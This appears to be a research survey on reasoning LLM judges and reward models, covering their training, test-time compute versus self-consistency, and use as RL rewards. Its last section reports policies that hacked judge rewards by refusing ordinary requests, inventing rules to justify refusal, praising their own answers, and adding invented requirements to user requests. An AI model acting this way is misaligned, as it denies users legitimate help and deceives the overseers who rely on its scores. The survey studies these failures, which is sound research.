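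An early test suggested that the choice of principles matters. On Chat Hard, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when it wrote its own principles (76.1% without them and 75.9% with them), while that of Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for Gemma. They used the test items' labels to choose those principles, so the result shows that good principles help, but not that a judge can find them for itself.

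Training had two stages. In the first, Gemma-2-27B learned from judgments by an older DeepSeek model, which judged each item three times. The researchers discarded the wrong judgments and dropped items that the older model got right all three times. They also collected some judgments by putting the correct verdict in the prompt as a hint, but the resulting critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 items, with a reward of +1 if the best candidate received the highest score and −1 otherwise.

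The main results are averages over four tests: RewardBench, RMB (a broad benchmark that includes harmlessness), and the two halves of PPE, the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. PPE Preference contains human choices between chatbot answers, and PPE Correctness contains right and wrong answers to checkable questions.

With a single judgment per item, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9. Without principles it scored 67.5, and without reinforcement learning 68.8. Removing the general instruction data from the first training stage had a larger effect than either, lowering the score after that stage from 68.8 to 63.3.

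A number-only reward model trained on compatible data scored 68.6, 1.3 points lower than the judge that writes critiques. It scored 4.3 points lower on RewardBench and 11.1 lower on RMB, but 3.6 higher on PPE Preference and 6.9 higher on PPE Correctness. The PPE Correctness result is unexpected, because its questions are checkable and Jayarao and colleagues found the largest gains from reasoning on mathematics and code. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that number-only models pick up hidden features of the question and answers, while a judge that writes critiques needs stronger reasoning to examine an answer thoroughly. They report that longer reasoning or a reference answer reduced this weakness.

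### Filtering judgments before the vote

DeepSeek-GRM votes by sampling several judgments and adding up each candidate's scores. With 32 samples, each total can range from 32 to 320, so two candidates are much less likely to tie than with a single score from 1 to 10.

A second model, called a meta reward model, can first estimate whether each judgment is correct. The system then keeps the half with the highest estimates and adds up only their scores.

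| Judgments per item | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | – |
| 1, always taking the likeliest token | 69.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that 32 votes score 3.1 points higher than a single randomly sampled judgment, or 4.9 points higher with the filter. But a developer who can make only one call would turn the randomness off and score 69.9. Compared with that, voting adds 1.1 points and filtered voting adds 2.9. Filtering also saves compute, because eight filtered judgments score higher than 32 unfiltered ones.

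A filter can make voting helpful on an item where most judgments are wrong. Suppose that 40 out of 100 judgments on an item are right, so voting will usually choose the wrong answer. If the filter keeps 30 of the right judgments and 20 of the wrong ones, p among the remaining judgments is 0.6, and voting helps.

However, the filter may be selecting critiques that favour the answer it would score highest, rather than critiques of higher quality. It is a number-only model, and each critique shows which candidate it favours. Selecting critiques this way would raise accuracy much as adding a second reward model to the vote would. The results are consistent with this. With 32 votes, the filter helped most on PPE Correctness (2.8 points), where the number-only model had its largest lead over DeepSeek-GRM, and least on RMB (1.3 points), where that model was furthest behind. Four benchmarks are too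 few to settle the question. A better test would compare the filter with a number-only model that sees the candidates but not the critiques.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that 32 unfiltered votes from the 27B judge did as well on RewardBench as a single judgment from a 671B model. But the larger model was trained on only 50,000 judgments, without reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours voting.

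### Four judges rewarded for their verdicts

Several groups have trained judges to write a longer reasoning trace before giving a verdict. The judges differ mainly in where their training pairs come from and how much reasoning they are trained on before reinforcement learning begins.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers, which need no human labels. For everyday requests, a language model produced the worse answer by slightly altering the request and answering the altered version. For mathematics, the worse answer was a solution with a wrong result. The reward was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

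EvalPlanner, an earlier system by several of the same researchers, learned from the same pairs. It writes a plan for the evaluation and then carries it out. Its training used two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred traces more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO normally uses a fixed set of traces, whereas GRPO has the model write new ones throughout training.

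RM-R1 first classifies each item as a reasoning task or a chat task. For reasoning tasks it solves the problem itself, and for chat it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to imitate about 8,700 traces from stronger models that were shown which answer was better. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

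For *Think-J* (2025), Huang, He and colleagues used only 707 starter traces, all from DeepSeek-R1. They tried both DPO and reinforcement learning. Besides scoring the verdict, the reinforcement-learning reward penalized badly formatted answers and included a term for how strongly the judge preferred its choice.

| Judge | Starting model | Training pairs | RewardBench before | RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
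| EvalPlanner | Llama, 70B | 22,000 artificial | – | 93.8% |
| J1 | Llama-3.3-70B | 22,000 artificial | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Mostly existing preference data | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| Think-J | Qwen2.5-32B | About 9,800 from existing preference data | 86.5% | 90.5% |

J1 and Think-J improved smaller models more than larger ones, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues found that RM-R1's training helped larger models more. On PPE's human preferences, J1 gained 3.9 points at 8B and only 0.4 at 70B. On RewardBench, J1's 8B version rose from 69.5% to 85.7%, but its training data may have resembled part of the test. RewardBench's Chat Hard category includes good answers to a question slightly different from the user's, and Whitehouse and colleagues made most of the worse answers in J1's training data the same way. The 8B judge's accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 46.1% to 80.3%.

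Training in general reasoning did not replace training in judging. DeepSeek had trained a version of the same 70B Llama model on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right with the two answers shown in either order. It scored 46.0%, slightly below the original model's 48.6%, while J1 scored 60.0%. The full R1, a much larger model with no special training as a judge, scored 68.9%.

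When both were trained on the same pairs, J1 also beat EvalPlanner on JudgeBench, by 42.0% to 30.2% at 8B and 60.0% to 56.6% at 70B. This suggests generating fresh traces during training is more useful than training on a fixed set. However, EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench at 70B.

A reward can also target a specific weakness, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the 8B judge only if it was right in both orders, the share of PPE Correctness pairs it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. They also trained a version that scores one answer at a time and is rewarded when the better answer in a pair gets the higher score. Answer order cannot affect this version, but two answers can get the same score.

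Those ties explain much of its apparent gain from repetition. Averaging 32 scores raised the 70B version's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. But a single pass had tied on 13.7% of pairs, and ties counted as errors. Guessing at random on those pairs would have added almost seven points. For the version that compares two answers directly, 32 votes added only 0.8 points.

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Chen, Li and colleagues show two judges comparing lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the more comprehensive list, but the other was labeled as better. RM-R1 chose the better-labeled list, and one reason it gave was that vision loss is untypical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. In training, RM-R1's verdict would still earn the full reward.

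### Separating reasoning from extra training

RM-R1's gain on RewardBench, from 85.8% to 91.4%, combines the effects of training and reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model to give only a verdict. The table compares the versions on RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style.

| Training | Reasons when judging | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
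|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, verdicts only | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Reasoning traces, then all pairs with verdicts only | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| About 9,000 pairs, verdicts only | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| The same 9,000 pairs with reasoning traces | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

On RewardBench, training on verdicts alone produced 5.1 of the 5.6 points. Reasoning mattered more on the other two benchmarks, where RM-R1 beat the verdict-only judge by 3.7 and 7.1 points. Part of the reason is that the stronger models' traces were of little use to a judge that did not reason when judging. The judge in the second row learned from the traces but was then trained to answer without reasoning, and it did little better than one that never saw them.

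The last two rows are the fairest comparison in the table because both judges were trained by imitation on the same pairs. The reasoning judge scored 0.2, 1.5 and 5.1 points higher, but it had the advantage of learning from traces produced by stronger models.

Huang and colleagues ran similar comparisons on two public sets of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

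| Method | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 68.8 | 77.4 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 58.8 | 77.5 | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| Imitation, verdict only | 54.6 | 83.5 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Number-only classifier | 83.9 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 |
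| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 82.0 |

Before training, asking Llama to reason lowered its accuracy by ten points but made no difference to Qwen's. After training, Think-J was the most accurate in every column, but its lead over the next best method shown was only 0.2 to 2.3 points. The comparison also favors Think-J, because Huang and colleagues report the better of its two training methods in each case.

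Some of the figures are doubtful. Llama's 54.6% is close to chance and far below its untrained score, so that training run may have failed. All five of Qwen's figures for imitation with reasoning on HelpSteer2 also appear in the paper as the results of a different reinforcement-learning method, so at least one set is probably wrong.

Reasoning may also protect a judge from bad labels. Huang and colleagues split HH-RLHF into four groups by the estimated quality of its pairs. With the two better groups, the classifier roughly matched or beat Think-J. With the two worse groups, it fell below chance, while Think-J remained fairly stable.

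None of these studies trained a verdict-only judge with the same reinforcement learning as the reasoning judge, so the effect of reasoning cannot be separated from the effect of the training method. Raychev and colleagues' 2026 study of story preferences also lacks this comparison.

### How long trained judges reason

Chen, Li and colleagues trained five versions of a 14B judge, each with a different token limit from 512 to 8,192, and tested each version at its own limit. Average accuracy across the three benchmarks rose with the limit. This design is fairer than budget forcing because each judge had a chance to learn to finish within its limit.

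Longer reasoning did not help in Think-J. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain a long deliberation followed by a short explanation, and Huang and colleagues removed the deliberation before training. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3-8B scored 84.1% on RewardBench when it started from the shortened traces, compared with 78.7% when it started from the full ones. Most pairwise versions of J1 settled at around 500 tokens, although their reward did not depend on length.

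The starting model may explain part of the difference. The 14B judge was built on a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. Among the 32B versions of RM-R1, the one built on such a model scored higher on RM-Bench (83.9 to 79.1), where it was especially strong in mathematics, but lower on RMB (69.8 to 73.0).

A judge of AI agents has the added difficulty of assessing a whole sequence of actions. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning judges for agents as still little explored. It criticizes the existing ones for giving only a score for each step, which an agent can learn to exploit and which does not show the agent how to correct a mistake.

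## Search experiments: judge compute against more candidate answers

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained a reasoning verifier that needed fewer candidate answers than a verifier that outputs only a number, but it wrote 32 rationales for each candidate. The same tokens could have been used to generate more candidates. A developer with a fixed amount of compute for each problem can generate more answers, check each answer more carefully, or drop the judge and take the most common final answer.

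The last method, self-consistency, takes a majority vote over the solver's answers instead of a judge's verdicts. It works only when a program can check whether two answers match, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

### A small budget

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 tokens per answer, a judge writes 2,000 tokens per check, and the budget for one problem is 66,000 tokens. Each answer has a 20% chance of being right. In each check, the judge approves a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. The system picks the answer with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

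| Checks per answer | Answers | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the system picks a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-consistency) | 66 | Over 99.9% | Depends on the wrong answers |
| 1 | 22 | 99% | 69% |
| 5 | 6 | 74% | 74% |
| 16 | 2 | 36% | 36% |

With one check per answer, some wrong answers get the same single approval as the right ones. Sixteen checks per answer separate right from wrong almost perfectly but leave only two attempts, which usually include no right answer. Five checks per answer work best here, provided the judge's errors vary from one check to the next. If the judge repeated its first verdict every time, the 74% would fall to 58%.

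Whether self-consistency picks the right answer depends on how often the wrong answers agree. About 13 of the 66 answers will be right, which is easily enough to win the vote if the wrong answers are all different. But if 30% of answers share the same mistake, self-consistency will usually pick the mistake, and generating more answers makes that more likely. A judge can still pick the right answer then.

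### Self-consistency against a reasoning judge

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods at equal compute. They used the same model as solver and judge, so the cost of S solutions with V checks each is proportional to

S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. In the example above, λ is 2.

In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and a copy of the model trained to write checks judged the solutions. With 32 checks per solution, the judge matched the accuracy of self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions. λ was 2 here as well, so each checked solution took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one. At equal compute, self-consistency was more accurate until the budget became large.

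The table shows how much more compute the judge needed than self-consistency, both to match it and to reach the reported gain over self-consistency's best result.

| Solver and judge | Problems | To match | To reach the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained judge | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
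| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | GPQA (science) | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The pattern also holds when the solver is a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. A gain of 3.8 points on 128 problems is about five problems, and a gain of 2.5 points on the 64 GPQA problems is fewer than two.

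The gains were larger on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. This fits the example, since the right answer is more likely to be in the minority on a hard problem.

The compute figures are also approximate. Singhi and colleagues set λ from the maximum lengths they allowed, 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a trained judge's check, rather than from the lengths the models produced. If the checks usually stopped early, the judge used less compute than the table shows.

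### Dividing the budget between solutions and checks

A developer who can afford a judge still has to decide how many solutions to generate and how often to check each one. Singhi and colleagues tried many combinations on MATH, found the most accurate one for each total budget C, and fitted curves of the form

S ∝ Cᵃ and V ∝ Cᵇ.

| Model | a (solutions) | b (checks) | With ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
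| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7× the solutions, 2.5× the checks |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6× the solutions, 2.1× the checks |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9× the solutions, 2.7× the checks |

In every case, the best number of solutions grew faster than the best number of checks per solution. Total checking still grows faster than solving, because each new solution needs its own checks.

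The exponents are rough, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the figures. When checking uses most of the compute, the budget is nearly proportional to S × V, so a and b should add up to about 1. The three sums are 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12. If the budget grew tenfold, following the Llama-3.3-70B curves exactly would use about 13 times the original compute.

### A cheap score combined with the vote

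A verifier that outputs only a score avoids most of the compute of judging because it doesn't generate text. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a 32B reasoning model. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute used to generate them. It took 1.7 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 24 minutes to generate the solutions.

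Choosing the solution with the highest score did worse than self-consistency on three of four tests. The researchers then weighted the vote by score, adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. Another method, pessimistic verification, averages those scores and subtracts a larger penalty for rarer answers.

Suppose there are nine candidate solutions to the bookstore problem. Five give $295 with an average score of 0.3, three give $280 with an average of 0.7, and one gives $115 with a score of 0.9. Self-consistency selects $295, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate selects $115. The weighted vote selects $280, the correct answer, because its scores total 2.1, compared with 1.5 for $295 and 0.9 for $115.

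| Method, 32 candidates | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution at random | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The combined methods beat self-consistency on all four tests by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to less than one problem. Montgomery and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random draws of candidates, which removes most of the random variation from sampling solutions, though the results still depend on which problems the competition set.

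They also compared the faster verifier with Heimdall, a 32B judge trained to reason about each solution before giving its verdict. Both were used with pessimistic verification, which also takes the vote into account. In about 24 minutes, a developer could either generate 32 solutions and score them with the faster verifier or generate 8 and have Heimdall check each one twice. On AIME 2025, the faster methods were more accurate at any budget below 22.5 minutes per problem, by up to 15.3 points. Heimdall did better at larger budgets, where generating more solutions added little.

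### Judging each step or the whole solution

Developers can also use more compute on a check by having the judge evaluate each step of a solution separately. This step-by-step judging makes one call per step, with the problem and the earlier steps as context. In outcome judging, the judge instead reads the whole solution and decides whether it is correct.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim et al., 2025) compares ways of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution. It uses ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 human-labelled solutions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed mistakes and false alarms.

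| Judge | One pass | Majority of eight passes | Step by step | Step by step with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The solutions average 7.6 steps, so step-by-step judging takes about as many calls as eight full passes, and it scored higher for all three judges. With a 32B judge, it also beat a 72B model trained to score steps by outputting only a number (78.3). But on GSM8K, the easiest part of the test, it lowered the R1-Distill-Qwen-32B judge's score from 83.9 to 80.3. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in one pass, so judging step by step did not make up for using a weaker judge.

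The prompt told the judge to consider only whether a step was logically correct, not whether it was likely to lead to the answer. The judge therefore avoided the hard problem Sunkaraneni and colleagues identified, which is recognising a valid step that leads nowhere.

### Eight candidates against 64

Kim and colleagues next used the judges for best-of-N selection on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code and science. Number-only verifiers chose from up to 64 candidates, while reasoning judges chose from 8 because each check took more compute. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over three solvers. With only one answer per problem, the solvers solved 38.2%.

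| Judge | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number-only, whole solution, 27B | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Number-only, steps, 72B | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Reasoning, step by step, 32B | 50.3% | – |
| Reasoning, whole solution, 32B | 51.1% | – |
| Reasoning, average of both scores, 32B | 52.0% | – |

The reasoning judges roughly matched or beat the number-only verifiers with an eighth of the candidates, and the researchers estimate that the judges used similar or less compute. The advantage over the best number-only verifier is 1.4 points, smaller than the 4.3% to 6.6% given in the paper's introduction. The 6.6% figure matches the gap between the combined judge and the 27B verifier.

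More candidates can also lower accuracy when the judge is poor, because each one is another chance to find a wrong answer that the judge overrates. With one 8B verifier that outputs only a number, the share of problems solved fell from 40.2% with two candidates to 35.5% with 64, which is lower than with a single answer.

Step-by-step judging was better at finding mistakes on ProcessBench but slightly worse at choosing final answers. It tended to reject solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers examined 90 of these rejections and found a real error in 44% of the flagged steps. Best-of-N scoring doesn't reward finding these errors because it checks only the final answer.

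Combining whole-solution and step-by-step judging helped mainly by breaking ties. After reasoning about a whole solution, the judge gave nearly the same probability to every candidate it accepted, as Wang, Zhang and Choi's results on written explanations would suggest. The step scores could separate those candidates. Checking steps only for candidates with whole-solution scores above 0.99 worked almost as well as checking them for every candidate, and used less compute.

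### Why the three studies reach different conclusions

Singhi and colleagues found that a reasoning judge used compute inefficiently at most compute budgets, while Kim and colleagues found it efficient. The main difference is what they compared it with. Kim and colleagues' main results don't include self-consistency, which picks the most common answer without a judge. Their results show that a reasoning judge can beat a number-only one when both pick the top-scoring candidate, but not that it beats having no judge. Montgomery and colleagues included both comparisons. They found that the number-only judge did worse than self-consistency when used alone, but better when combined with the vote.

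The comparison also depends on the relative size of solver and judge. Kim and colleagues estimate compute as parameters multiplied by tokens. In their example, a 70B solver writes 1,000 tokens and a 7B judge writes 3,000, so judging adds 30% to the compute for each candidate. Eight judged candidates then use less than a sixth as much compute as 64 unjudged ones. If a 7B solver works with a 32B judge and the lengths stay the same, eight judged candidates use almost twice as much compute as 64 unjudged ones. Singhi and colleagues used one model for both roles, so their experiments did not include a large solver with a small judge.

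Although their conclusions differ, the studies agree that generating more solutions is the better use of compute at first, and that a reasoning judge becomes worthwhile once self-consistency has levelled off. The budget at which this happens will change with better models. In Singhi and colleagues' tests, a trained judge needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy. No solver or judge in the three search comparisons had more than 72 billion parameters, so the crossover points may not apply to current frontier models.

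Self-consistency also can't be used for much of what judges do, because two correct programs or two good essays rarely match word for word. Kim and colleagues found that reasoning judges' advantage over verifiers that output only a number was especially clear on code.

### Judges inside the search

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, code and instruction following. Their benchmark, JETTS, measures how much a judge improves a solver's results. The baseline is the single answer the solver gives with randomness turned off, and a judge's helpfulness is

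(result with the judge − baseline) / (best possible choice − baseline).

A judge's helpfulness is 0.2 if its choices give 64% when the baseline is 60% and a perfect choice among the candidates would give 80%. A negative value means the developer would do better without the judge.

When judges picked from ten finished answers by comparing every pair, the best judge scored 0.177, against 0.113 for the best reward model that outputs only a number. Most judges improved results on instruction following, fewer did on mathematics, and most made code worse. No judge reliably beat self-consistency on the two mathematics sets where the researchers could apply it. Two 70B judges clearly beat it in some cases, but mostly with weaker solvers.

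Scoring each answer separately takes 10 calls instead of 45, but the judges gave so many answers the top score that the result depended heavily on how the system broke ties.

In beam search, a judge selects among partial answers while the solver is still writing. The solver proposed ten versions of the next line, the judge kept the best five, and the solver wrote two continuations of each. The best judge reached a helpfulness of 0.138, while a 7B model trained to score steps, which outputs only a number, reached 0.195. Having the solver finish each draft before the judge evaluated it helped seven of the ten judges on mathematics but only five on code.

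Differences in the judges and the task may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose reasoning judges beat step verifiers that output only a number. JETTS used older judges that write short explanations or none, and had them predict whether an unfinished answer was promising. Kim and colleagues used reasoning models and had them check only whether each step of a finished solution was correct.

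A search can also check less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of steps between checks. With a strong mathematical solver, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on MATH problems, using roughly a quarter of the compute that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%. A weaker solver did best on those problems with a check at every step. At large compute budgets, checking every second step with a 7B verifier beat checking every step with a 1.5B one. All the verifiers output only a number. A reasoning judge uses more compute per check, which would make frequent checks harder to justify, but the study did not test one.

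### Whether a judge's critique helps the solver

A judge that writes reasons can tell the solver what to fix, which a number-only verifier cannot do. In the last JETTS task, a judge criticised an answer and the solver could revise it up to nine times. The judge then chose from all the versions.

Zhou and colleagues compared the result of revision with both the original answer and the judge's choice from ten independent answers, and counted the less favourable comparison. On this measure, where 1 means no improvement, every judge that could write critiques scored between 0.941 and 0.996. Revision sometimes beat one of the two alternatives, but it did not clearly beat both on any dataset. Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers more than the other solvers did, yet the judges chose its original answer more often than any single revision.

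The researchers read more than 100 of the revisions to find out why. Some critiques praised a wrong answer for being easy to follow, so the solver had no reason to look for the mistake. Others complained about minor points of style in a correct answer, and the solver sometimes replaced it with a wrong one.

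## Reinforcement learning with reasoning judges as the reward

In the search experiments, a judge chose among answers that a solver had already written. Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores to train the solver, which is then called the policy. Over many prompts, the policy learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including answers that the judge overrates. Reward hacking is when the judge's scores go up while the answers get no better or get worse.

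### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's answers is worthless but gets a 9 from the judge, while the rest are decent and get a 6. On a fixed test, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. In best-of-16 selection, the judge picks a worthless answer on about 1.6% of prompts. Unconstrained reinforcement learning would eventually make almost every answer worthless, because the worthless answers earn the highest reward.

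With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training instead maximises

(average score) − β · (KL divergence from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model and r(y) is its score. In the example, worthless answers would make up 2% of the total at β = 1, 29% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.25. A flaw that barely shows on a benchmark can therefore decide how training turns out.

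This may be one reason Malik and colleagues found only a weak link between reward models' benchmark scores and the performance of policies trained with them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, describes a checklist judge that was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

### An experiment with a gold-standard judge

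Liu, Yu and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges as rewards in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated the scores of a "gold-standard" judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. This design, which follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, supplies plenty of consistent labels, but they come from another judge.

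The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. Non-reasoning judges with 1.7B to 14B parameters learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges with 1.7B to 8B parameters first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning traces as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of

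1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the small judge's score. A judge that was three points off earned 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed output.

The researchers then used the small judges to train three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges had not seen. They compared the scores from the judge used in training with those from the gold-standard judge on 1,000 held-out prompts. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

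On a fixed test, fine-tuning removed most of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. It raised the 14B non-reasoning judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3. In a separate test of judges that compared two answers, however, fine-tuning only narrowed the reasoning judges' lead from 5.2 points to 4.8.

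### Scores during training

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges. The policies' gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help either. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B judge, and the policy hacked the reward every time. These values may have been too small. In the worked example, almost all answers would be worthless with a β of 0.1, although the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards.

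Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned near-maximum scores from the judge used in training, but their gold-standard scores rose too. Those gold-standard scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, gold-standard scores still eventually fell, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

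When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge as well, so the results above support reasoning judges less strongly than they appear to. The general strategy was to refuse an ordinary request, invent a rule that justified the refusal, and add text praising the response. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found this strategy throughout. The gold-standard judge gave the top score to one such response, which refused to write a short essay on good habits.

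The gold-standard judge's prompt already warned it about answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The same Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, and the policies built on the two Qwen models did not do as well.

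### Changing how the judge reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high gold-standard scores. The table shows the result of training policies against each judge, alongside that judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on the fixed test.

| Judge | Reasons first | Agreement | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | No | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
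| 14B with rubrics | No | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, imitation first | Yes | 85.9 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, imitation first | Yes | 89.3 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, imitation first, medium effort | Yes | 86.0 | Mixed, below high effort |
| 8B, imitation first, low effort | Yes | 79.9 | Worse reward hacking than at medium effort |

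Agreement on the fixed test did not predict whether policies would hack the reward. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet policies trained against it still hacked the reward. The gold-standard judge had written those rubrics for each prompt, so having its criteria was not a substitute for its reasoning.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough. The judges trained only by reinforcement learning, as J1 was, reasoned before scoring but had never seen the gold-standard judge's traces, and the policies trained against them hacked the reward. A Qwen3-4B reasoning judge with no fine-tuning produced little improvement.

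Longer reasoning was associated with better results. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens on average, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. But each judge had been trained to imitate traces that the gold-standard judge wrote at the same effort, and the gold-standard judge normally ran at high effort. So the high-effort judge had both the longest traces and the closest match to the gold-standard judge used for evaluation.

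The results were similar when an 8B judge compared answers in pairs. The policy trained against the reasoning judge again used manipulation to earn high gold-standard scores. It added invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. The policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Training took about six times as long because of the extra comparisons.

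### What a gold-standard score can show

The gold-standard judge could give a policy's answers a high score because they are good or because it makes the same mistake as the judge used in training. A disagreement between the two judges is more informative, since at least one of them must be wrong.

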